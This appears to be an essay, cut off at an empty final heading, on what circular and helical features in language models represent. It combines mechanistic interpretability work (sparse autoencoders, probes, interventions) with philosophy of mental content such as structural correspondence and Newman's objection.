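# Structural representation and the content of circular, helical and other curved features in neural networks

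## Curved features and three questions about what they represent

A curved feature is a set of internal states of a neural network that lie along a curved line, such as a circle or a helix, where each position on the line corresponds to a different value of one concept. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of trained networks to learn how they compute, have described many others. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives examples that include months, numbers, years and colours. Philosophers of mind have asked for much longer what makes an inner state stand for one thing and not another. For curved features, the question is whether the shape helps determine what the feature represents, or is a convenient picture of states that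 get their meaning some other way.

### Activations as points in a space

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. For a given input, each unit takes on a number, its activation, which depends on the activations of the units that feed it. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector. A layer of three units would give three numbers, which one could plot as a point in three-dimensional space. Layers in language models have thousands of units, and nobody can picture a space with thousands of axes, but any two points in it still have a distance between them, and any two arrows from the origin still form an angle. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls such a space a state space. Each unit supplies one axis, and the layer's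 activity at a moment is one point.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The initial vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, apart from a contribution that marks its position. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, and a small network applied to each position separately adds a further update. The vector for "bank" therefore moves in a different direction after "water" and "mud" than after "loan". Interpretability researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as the main pathway through the model.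 After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

One can cut this process at any depth. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding treats the layers below the cut as an upstream system that produces the vectors and the layers above it as a downstream system that turns them into an output. The text affects the prediction only through the vectors at the cut, so researchers look for representations there.

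### From directions to a circle

The usual account of how these vectors carry meaning is the linear representation hypothesis, or the direction view for short. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and a point's distance along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. If a model has a direction for furriness, to use Beckmann and Queloz's example, a text about a cat should produce a vector that reaches far along it and a text about a brick should not. An activation is then a sum, $s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + \dots$, in which each $w$ is a direction, each $s$ is a strength, and nearly all the strengths are close to zero. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", which could be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art" but is unlikely to include "baseball". There are far more concepts than units in a layer, but they fit because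 a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to one another.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them that way. A single clear exception is enough to refute the strong version. The weak version is compatible with nearly anything, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

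The week shows where a single direction runs into trouble. Laid out along a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends of the week are as far apart as they can be, although Monday follows Sunday just as Tuesday follows Monday. Seven directions at right angles, one per day, avoid that but put every pair of days at the same distance, so the order of the week disappears. A circle keeps it. Put Monday at angle zero and each later day a seventh of a turn further round, so that day number $k$, counting from Monday as 0, has the coordinates

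$$(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)).$$

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps away from each other are 1.56 apart, and days three steps away are 1.95 apart. Monday is equally close to Sunday and Tuesday.

The circle needs both coordinates because no single line through the plane recovers the order of the week. Along the axis through Monday, Tuesday has the same position as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. Tilting the axis slightly towards Tuesday gives all seven days different positions, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

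*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that trained language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and presented this as evidence against the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. Such a shape is called a feature manifold, which is a low-dimensional, usually curved set of activations whose points correspond to the values of one concept. The idea, as described in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), is that a network may encode a feature's value as well as whether it is present. For example, it may encode that a weekday is under discussion and also that the day is Tuesday.

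Curved features depart from the direction view less than they may seem to. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), points out that the original statement of the hypothesis combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling up. A weekday circle conflicts with the first claim but can satisfy the second, since one can add the whole circle to other features and scale it down to zero. Each point on the circle then lies on its own ray from the centre, and each ray is a direction, so there is still a direction for Tuesday. But it belongs to a continuous family of directions, and nothing in the geometry distinguishes seven of them from the rest.

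### Vehicle, content and error

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known interpretability papers in which "feature" refers in one sentence to something inside the network, such as a direction, and in another to something the network detects, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing. The content is what that state represents, and so determines what would make it correct or mistaken. On a street map, the vehicle is a pattern of ink and the content is an arrangement of streets. In the weekday case, the vehicles are patterns of activation, and the circle describes how they are arranged. Labelling the points on the circle with day names adds a proposal about their content.

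Representing differs from merely carrying information in that a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not an error. Harding accordingly lists three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern bears information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Suppose a text mentions a meeting on Tuesday, but the activation lands where texts about Wednesday normally put it, so later layers process the text as though the meeting were on Wednesday. If the content of that state is Wednesday, the network has misrepresented the day.

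Explaining why the content is Wednesday is harder than it looks. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the classic kind of example, in which flies cause a certain state in a frog's nervous system and bees occasionally cause it too. The state could mean *fly*, in which case it is mistaken when a bee causes it, or it could mean *fly or bee*, in which case it is never mistaken. The causes are the same on both readings, so we cannot use a list of causes to decide between them. This is the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to work by Jerry Fodor in 1984. The misplaced Tuesday raises the same problem, because that region of activation space could mean either *Wednesday* or *Wednesday, or Tuesday in a text like this one*.

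Many philosophers hold that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the state is supposed to respond to or be used for, given the history of selection that shaped it. Evolution supplies much of that history in animals, and training is the obvious candidate in a trained network. Philosophers still don't agree on how such a history would fix a single content.

### Domain, assignment and grain

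The question "What does the weekday circle represent?" contains at least three questions, and an argument that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

The first is the *domain question* of which set of things the shape represents. The circle might represent days, as periods of time, or it might represent the words "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. The names follow one another in recitation and in text in the same cyclic order as the days, so a shape that matches one set will match the other. Williams describes the worry in general form: a correspondence between a network's states and some structure in the world may be a by-product of a second correspondence, with a different structure, and the second may be the explanatory one. For a model that has only received text, words are the natural candidate for that second structure.

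This is closely related to what philosophers call the distality problem. A dog causes a pattern of light on the retina, which causes a state in the brain, and the problem is to explain why that state is about the dog and not the pattern. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat this as a separate challenge from the disjunction problem, and call the demand that one theory solve both "the hard problem". The same sort of causal chain leads to the weekday circle, from days to writers to words to activations.

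The *assignment question* asks which item each point stands for. Even if the circle represents days, its shape doesn't settle which point is Monday, because the shape is just seven evenly spaced points on a ring, with no first one. The question can seem trivial because researchers colour the points according to the texts that produced them, and so take the point produced by texts about Monday to be Monday. But this identifies the point by its cause rather than by the shape. Anyone who thinks that shape fixes content has to say what else, besides the shape, determines which point stands for Monday.

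The *grain question* is how specific a value each point expresses, and whether points between the observed ones express anything. Researchers typically get a weekday circle by averaging the activations for each day, which yields seven points, and then fitting a smooth curve through them. The fitting procedure creates the arc between Monday and Tuesday. A point halfway along it might mean midnight, or that the text leaves open which of the two days is meant, or nothing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a "continuous manifold assumption", the idea that points all over a manifold correspond to meaningful values of the concept, and observes that interpreting or steering a model by its manifold often takes this for granted. In a note for Anthropic, Olah suggests that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some reason to think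 the representation really is continuous. The grain question also applies close to the seven points, where an activation two degrees past Monday could express a slightly later time or be Monday with some noise.

### Labels and matching shapes

There are two broad ways to read content off a network, and curved features bring them into competition.

One method is to label each direction separately by what activates it. A researcher collects the texts on which a direction is strongest and writes down what they share. The directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two measures test the label. Specificity is how likely the concept is to be present when the direction is active, and sensitivity is how likely the direction is to be active when the concept is present. The method answers the assignment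 question quickly, since a direction that is active on texts about Monday gets the label "Monday". But it inherits the disjunction problem, because any list of activating texts fits more than one description. Separate labels also don't record that Monday's neighbour is Tuesday. Goodfire makes this objection, arguing that such labels describe what is local to a point on a curve and miss what the curve as a whole is about.

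The other way starts from the whole shape. On structural-correspondence accounts, as Williams sets them out, internal states can be paired with external things so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. For example, distance around the ring might match the number of days from one day of the week to another. A point gets its content from its place in the pattern, as a dot on a map does, so the approach may help explain what is represented by intermediate points that no text has ever produced.

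Its characteristic weakness, that resemblance alone does not determine what something represents, is also old. Modern causal theories of content developed partly in reaction to theories based on resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Dennis Stampe's 1977 example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles Trudy just as well, so resemblance cannot be what makes it a picture of Judy. Almost any collection of states also matches a great many things under some pairing, so hardly any defender of the approach thinks that a structural match is enough by itself. Defenders usually also require that the system exploit the match, and that doing so explain its success at some task.

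### Decoding and use

Both approaches therefore need evidence about what a network does with its states, but much of the available evidence concerns only what an observer can do with them. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. If a probe recovers the day of the week from a layer's activity, the layer carries information about the day. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this as mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left once $Y$ is known. Seven equally likely days give about 2.8 bits of uncertainty. A perfect probe shows that the activation removes all of this uncertainty, but it would show the same even if no later layer responded to the weekday plane. Yetman compares this to a map of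 Toronto that its owner uses only to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets, but that information plays no part in what the owner does.

To find out whether the network uses a value, researchers change an internal activation and measure the effect on later processing or output. For the weekday circle, they might run the model on a sentence about Tuesday, stop at a chosen layer, and replace the two coordinates in the weekday plane with those typical of Thursday. They would leave every other component of the vector unchanged and run the remaining layers. If the continuation now fits Thursday, and a change of equal size in an unrelated direction has no such effect, the model relies on that plane for the day. If nothing changes, the model may not be using the circle in this task, however clearly it shows up in a plot. A model could even represent the months in a circle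 but do calendar arithmetic another way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) investigate this possibility in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

Millière and Buckner suggest that interventions can also be used to study error. When a model gives a wrong output, they propose checking whether the state had the value that would explain it, then correcting the state to see whether the output becomes correct. They add that this presupposes a standard of correctness, which the intervention cannot provide.

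An edit can also push the network into a state that no real text produces, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. For the arcs between days, Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for evidence both that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect later behaviour as intermediate values of the concept should. Even a clean result can leave the domain question unanswered. Moving a state from Tuesday to Thursday should make the model write about Thursday whether the circle represents the days or their names.

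## What labelling directions one at a time says about a curve

### How a direction gets its label

A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. For each activation vector $x$ it computes a much longer list of strengths, $z$, one for every direction in its dictionary, and uses them to rebuild $x$. Engels and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises, added up over many activations, as

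$$\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex).$$

Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$. The columns of $D$ are the directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no strength is ever negative. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second counts the nonzero strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalized. A count has no useful gradient for training, so in practice researchers use a smoother penalty, or keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero. The formula has no term for what a direction means or how one direction should lie relative to another.

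The labels come afterwards, usually from a language model that is given example tokens and the direction's strength on each. In Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such directions, GPT-3.5-turbo labelled direction 1074 in a dictionary of 16,384 for the model Gemma-2B as mentions of the term "ADD". Many labels are less specific. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that some units respond to several unrelated patterns, and that forcing one description onto such a unit produces a vague generalisation.

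### Four labels for one plane

Suppose a layer places the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, and an analyst describes the plane with two axes, the first running through Monday. The analyst then turns both axes clockwise by 77 degrees, so that the first one points midway between Saturday and Sunday. The days have these coordinates before and after the turn:

| Day | First axis | Second axis | First axis, turned | Second axis, turned |
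|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.62 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 0.22 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 0.90 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

If we label each axis by the texts with the highest values on it, the first axis gets "Monday and the days next to it" and the second gets "midweek". After we turn the axes, the labels become "the weekend" and "the start of the week". The activations and the network's weights and outputs stay the same.

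Each of the four labels correctly describes the texts on which its axis is high. The labels can still mislead, because "the weekend" sounds like a concept that the network has singled out. If the analyst turned the axes back by a seventh of a circle, the first axis would be just as high on Sunday and Monday, a pair that is geometrically like the weekend but has no English name.

### When a plane does not split into two features

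One might hope that some particular pair of axes is the right one. Engels and colleagues define a multi-dimensional feature so as to test for this. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes divides the coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The feature is *separable*. The two groups are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names.
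- The feature is a *mixture*. Its distribution is a sum of two parts that never overlap, and one part has fewer dimensions: $p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b)$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and $\delta(b)$ confines the first part to $b = 0$. Their example is breeds of dog with a separate axis for each breed, so that no two axes are active together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

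The weekday circle is clearly not separable. In the table, the position on the second axis identifies the day, and therefore fixes the position on the first. The mutual information between the axes measures this dependence, and would be zero if they were independent. For seven equally likely points, it is 2.81 bits for most orientations of the axes, with a minimum of 1.95 bits when an axis passes through a day.

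Read literally, the formula for the mixture condition counts seven exact points as a mixture, because a straight line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the distribution. A continuous circle avoids this, since any line crosses it in at most two points, which have zero probability. So whether the week is irreducible in the strict sense depends on whether the network also produces points along the arcs between the days.

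Because real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no conditions with two scores. One is the lowest mutual information at any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line, where "close" means within a tenth of the root-mean-square distance from it. In GPT-2, the days scored 0.95 bits and 47.5 per cent. Although nearly half of the points for the days lay close to one line, typical groups of directions did worse on both scores. On a combined ranking of 1,000 groups, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

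Irreducibility describes only how activations are distributed, as the paper acknowledges. Its definition involves no intervention, so the scores alone cannot establish that later layers use the plane. Engels and colleagues test that in separate experiments by moving activations around the circle. The scores do support the claim that two independent labels, one per axis, would describe the weekday plane poorly.

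### Seven good labels and no order

A sparse autoencoder is unlikely to learn only two axes for the circle's plane, as Engels and colleagues explain. Both axes would have to be active to rebuild most points, and the penalty applies to each. With one direction per day, each day needs only one non-zero strength. Strengths also cannot be negative, so two directions could reach only the wedge of the plane between them. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to contain many directions for the one circle.

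In the simplest case there are seven directions, one for each day of the week, and an automatic labeller labels them "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. These labels are excellent by the usual standards, because each direction is active when the text concerns its day and inactive otherwise.

A list of labels leaves out the order of the weekdays. The seven names can be arranged round a ring in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and the same labels fit all of them. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes a general argument of this kind. Even if an autoencoder rebuilt every activation perfectly and every label were exact, someone could use the list to construct a second activation space in which the same features are active on the same texts but their directions are random. The copy would hold less information than the original, and a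 model could do less with it. On this view, the order of the weekdays is more interesting than the fact that they share a plane.

The dictionary still contains the order of the days, although the labels don't. On an ideal circle the cosine of the angle between two day directions is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart, so anyone with the seven columns of $D$ can work out the order of the week. Apollo Research anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that a giant matrix of directions explains no more than the network's weights do. That seems right for a dictionary of a hundred million directions, but it is too harsh for seven columns, whose angles can be listed in a sentence. The order is lost when each direction is described by itself, and a description of the whole group could keep it.

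To find their circles, Engels and colleagues clustered dictionary directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. Monday and Thursday can fall in the same cluster even though they point in almost opposite directions, because a chain of close neighbours connects them. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

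### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask when an autoencoder's directions add up to a coherent account of a curve. They start from a model in which an activation is a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is a point on the manifold for concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that point into activation space. A text about a warm Tuesday in 1987 might contribute one point from a temperature line, one from the weekday circle and one from a curve of years. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the ordinary view that concepts are directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to define exactly what would count as success, but do not claim that real networks obey it.

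They count it as success when a small, fixed group of directions rebuilds every point of the manifold to within a chosen error, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They call this *capture*. A circle has one degree of freedom but occupies a plane, so capturing it should take two directions. A helix should take three. The alternative is *tiling*, in which different directions cover different stretches of the curve. In one form, *shattering*, the stretches hardly overlap, as when each day has its own direction. In the other, *dilution*, several redundant directions are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve.

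Their theorem gives a condition for capture. Let the manifold lie in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace, and suppose that some $k$ directions in the dictionary span exactly that subspace. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the autoencoder rebuilds the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$, then those $k$ directions alone rebuild it with an error of at most a fixed multiple of $\lambda$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the bound is 1/3, so every pair of directions must be at least 70 degrees from parallel. For a helix the bound is 1/5, or about 78 degrees. Seven day directions on a circle break the condition at once, with cosines of 0.62 between neighbours.

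The theorem concerns an idealised encoder that searches the dictionary for the best few directions and may use negative strengths. An ordinary autoencoder can use only non-negative strengths. If it builds a circle centred on the origin from directions in the circle's own plane, it needs at least three of them to reach every point. Any three lines through a point in a plane include two that meet at 60 degrees or less. The cosine of that angle is at least 0.5, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 1/3, so an autoencoder that builds the circle this way cannot meet the theorem's condition.

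To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues first built data from known shapes. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, helices, spheres and Möbius strips, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 directions, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four directions could be active. When fewer could be active, unrelated shapes had to share directions, and when more could, the autoencoders used many redundant directions for each shape.

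They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and selected directions one by one according to how much of a given manifold each explained. The explained share levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the manifold's dimension, which is the sign of dilution. Two or three directions would have been enough if the autoencoders had captured the manifolds. On the weekday manifold, individual directions responded most to particular days. On the manifold of years, some directions were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade. "Years ending in 7" would be a true label for one of the last-digit directions, but it would reveal little about the curve that the direction belongs to.

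Bhalla and colleagues also compared different autoencoders trained on the same layer. The directions the autoencoders learned matched only weakly, but the autoencoders agreed closely when the comparison covered only the activations on one manifold. A list of labels therefore depends partly on which autoencoder the researcher trained, while the shape of the curve is much more stable. Bhalla and colleagues warn that a direction inspected on its own can suggest a spurious meaning.

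Bhalla and colleagues also disagree with Engels and colleagues about how to regroup the pieces. For the three manifolds they tested (days, colours and temperature), cosines between directions did not separate the groups well, and statistics about which directions are active together did better. They fitted a model in which a coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether directions $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. Capture gives positive couplings, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives both. This method works well for finding that seven directions belong together, but it may not recover their order. If exactly one day direction is active on each input and all days are equally common, every pair has the same statistics, so one has to use the angles between directions to recover the order of the days.

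### The curve of words that rhyme with "-ore"

The days of the week are an easy case, because a reader who sees the seven names will supply the order from memory. Goodfire gives a harder example, a curve in a language model on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end.

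Goodfire lists the 23 autoencoder directions that rebuild this curve, with their automatic labels. More than half of the labels concern strings of letters, such as words beginning with "Hor", "Sor-" or "import-", names containing "tor" or "kor", and the token "Nor". Others seem unrelated to the rest, such as human evolutionary history, the sides of triangles, and boundaries between XML tags. None mentions rhyme or sound. A careful reader might guess from the list that the letters "or" were involved, but most of the labels concern the beginnings of words, and rhyme depends on the ends.

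This is good evidence that 23 separate labels can fail to suggest what a curve's points have in common, but weaker evidence that the curve represents sound. Goodfire's reading is also a label, which people wrote after looking at the words along the curve. It covers more of the data in fewer words than the 23 labels do, but neither it nor they show whether the model uses the curve for rhyming. The essay describes no experiment in which moving an activation along the curve changes how the model rhymes.

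### What separate labels get right

A label for a single direction can still correctly describe something the network can use. Suppose a later unit measures how far each activation on the circle of seven days extends along the Monday direction. Monday scores 1.00, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. The same method works for every other day. A layer that only has to detect Monday can therefore ignore the circle. Even Goodfire, which argues for studying whole curves, describes linear models as surprisingly powerful.

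Research from 2026 on single neurons strengthens this side. Neurons are the hidden units of the small network inside each transformer block, and each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. For years, most of the field thought neurons mixed too many unrelated functions to be interpreted one at a time, which is a large part of why sparse autoencoders exist. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder directions do. In October, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak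 activations and what one counts as one thing.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on a related model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model given the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number, and the biggest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron has a clear label, a full account of one prediction may have to list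 a very large number of neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label does not mention John because it is based only on the texts that activate the neuron. A label based on what the neuron adds would correct this.

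Neuron labels avoid the problem raised by the rotation example, where nothing in the weekday plane favours one pair of axes. The network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes at that point would change the network's output. A neuron's label therefore describes a unit of the network itself and does not depend on an analyst's choice of axes.

These tests don't show whether the neurons' directions reflect the order of the week. Seven neurons, each active for one day, could do equally well on all of them whether the vectors they add lie in order round a circle or all at right angles to one another. In the circular case, a neuron that pushes the activation one unit towards Monday also moves it 0.62 units towards Tuesday and Sunday, and 0.90 units away from Thursday and Friday. If the vectors are at right angles, the same push doesn't move the activation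 towards or away from any other day. The neuron's label is "Monday" in both networks, but anything downstream that depends on how close two days are would behave differently.

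## Structural correspondence and what the symmetry of a circle leaves open

### What counts as a match

Seven day vectors in order round a circle match the week in a way that seven vectors at right angles do not, and theories that ground content in structure start from matches of this kind. Chris Swoyer's 1991 definition, one of several that Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, compares, has one pattern of relations "mirror" another, which is a metaphor. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gave a more exact version in 2018, which Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, restates. Take a set of vehicles $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with a relation $V$ between them, and a set of items $h_1, h_2, \dots$ with a relation $H$ between them. There is a structural correspondence if some function $f$ assigns an item to every vehicle, leaves no item out, and satisfies

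$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

For the week, $V$ could be "a seventh of a turn apart" and $H$ could be "adjacent days". With the usual labels, the condition holds for all 21 pairs of points. If we swap the labels "Tuesday" and "Friday", the condition fails because Monday's point is then next to Friday's.

The function may map many vehicles to one item. A layer produces a slightly different activation for every text, so thousands of activations map to Monday. Suppose each activation lies within 12 degrees of the centre for its day. Two activations for the same day are then at most 24 degrees apart, two for adjacent days are between 27 and 76 degrees apart, and all other pairs are at least 78 degrees apart. If $V$ is "between 27 and 76 degrees apart", the formula holds for every pair. Mathematicians call a map that preserves relations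 a homomorphism, although the usual definition requires only the left-to-right half of Shea's formula. An isomorphism must also be one-to-one and preserve relations in both directions. Averaging the activations for each day leaves seven points and makes the weekday map an isomorphism.

Maley argues that isomorphism is too strict a requirement for representation. A thermometer that rises in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100 has 101 heights, but there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees. Maley maps temperatures to heights, so many temperatures share a height, and the step size is the thermometer's resolution. Shea maps in the opposite direction, from vehicles to items, so many activations can stand for one day.

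A match is useful because one can reason about the vehicles and apply the result to the items. For example, one can find the day five days after Saturday by counting five points round the circle from Saturday to reach Thursday. Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* makes it a condition that any account of scientific representation must meet.

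### Why matches are cheap

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members so that a relation $R$ holds between members of one exactly when a relation $S$ holds between their partners.
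2. A relation is any set of pairs, which was Russell's own definition.
3. Take any collection with the right number of members, pair it with the first in any way, and let $S$ hold between two members exactly when $R$ holds between their partners. By premise 2, $S$ is a relation.
4. Every collection therefore has every structure that its number of members allows.

So if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know at most how many things the world contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that this is damaging because knowledge of the external world should come from experience, but the argument implies that we could discover only the number of things that way.

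This argument applies easily to the weekday circle. In a footnote, Newman illustrates what he calls cyclical structure with four people, A, B, C and D, where A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and nobody knows anyone else. Their acquaintances form a cycle, though nothing about the group is round. We can also pair seven unrelated objects on a desk with the seven weekday points and call two objects "adjacent" when their points are neighbours. The circle then corresponds to the objects exactly as well as it does to the week.

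One can do the same with the vehicles. Maley pairs temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 degrees with column heights of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres, then defines an order in which the heights run 12, 44, 5. Under that definition the scrambled thermometer preserves the order of the temperatures, although nobody would call its column an analogue of temperature.

Nelson Goodman attacked resemblance more generally. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of his much older essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", Goodman (2020) observes that one ten-cent coin is not a picture of another, however alike they are. He also argues that we cannot measure resemblance by counting shared properties. If every class of things counts as a property, then in a universe of $n$ things any two of them share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. In a universe of only the seven weekday points, Monday's would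 share 32 properties with Tuesday's and 32 with Thursday's. Counting only the important properties does not solve the problem, Goodman argues, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. For example, a pilot compares suitcases by weight, while the owners compare them by destination.

*Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of FIU lecture notes on Goodman, points out that resemblance also runs in both directions, while representation usually doesn't. Likewise, if the circle is isomorphic to the week, the week is isomorphic to the circle, but the week doesn't represent a pattern of activations.

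### Which relations count

The natural reply is that made-up relations don't count. Newman considered a version that separates "real" relations from "fictitious" ones, which are only lists of pairs. He answered that, given such a list, it is easy to find a real relation that holds between the same pairs. Suppose four events are named $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the list pairs $a$ with each of the others. "Named by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that picks out the same pairs. Russell would have to say that this relation is trivial and his own is important, but he had no way to compare the importance of relations when he knew only which things they held between.

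Researchers who study a network are in a better position because they know what the angle between two activations is and can measure it. Newman allows that a statement about structure can be informative when it concerns a definite relation. There is also good reason to prefer angles and distances to Maley's invented order, because later layers work with weighted sums of activations, so what they can easily separate or treat alike depends on how the activations lie relative to one another.

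If we fix both relations in advance, the match is no longer trivial. If the texts determine which point goes with which day, and the seven points fall round the ring in a random order, the chance that neighbouring points go with neighbouring days is 1 in 360. So a weekday circle in the right order is a real discovery about a network.

It still falls far short of a discovery about content. The seven notes of a major scale also form a cycle, since the first note recurs an octave higher. "Next note up" is no more artificial than "next day", so restricting ourselves to natural relations excludes the objects on the desk but not the scale.

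Artiga gives an even simpler case. A cell in a cricket's ear is on when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat, and off otherwise. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the usual background noise. The two states of the cell then correspond structurally to the two conditions outside it. Both relations are ordinary physical ratios, but the correspondence adds nothing to the observation that the cell detects ultrasound.

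### Any algorithm in any network

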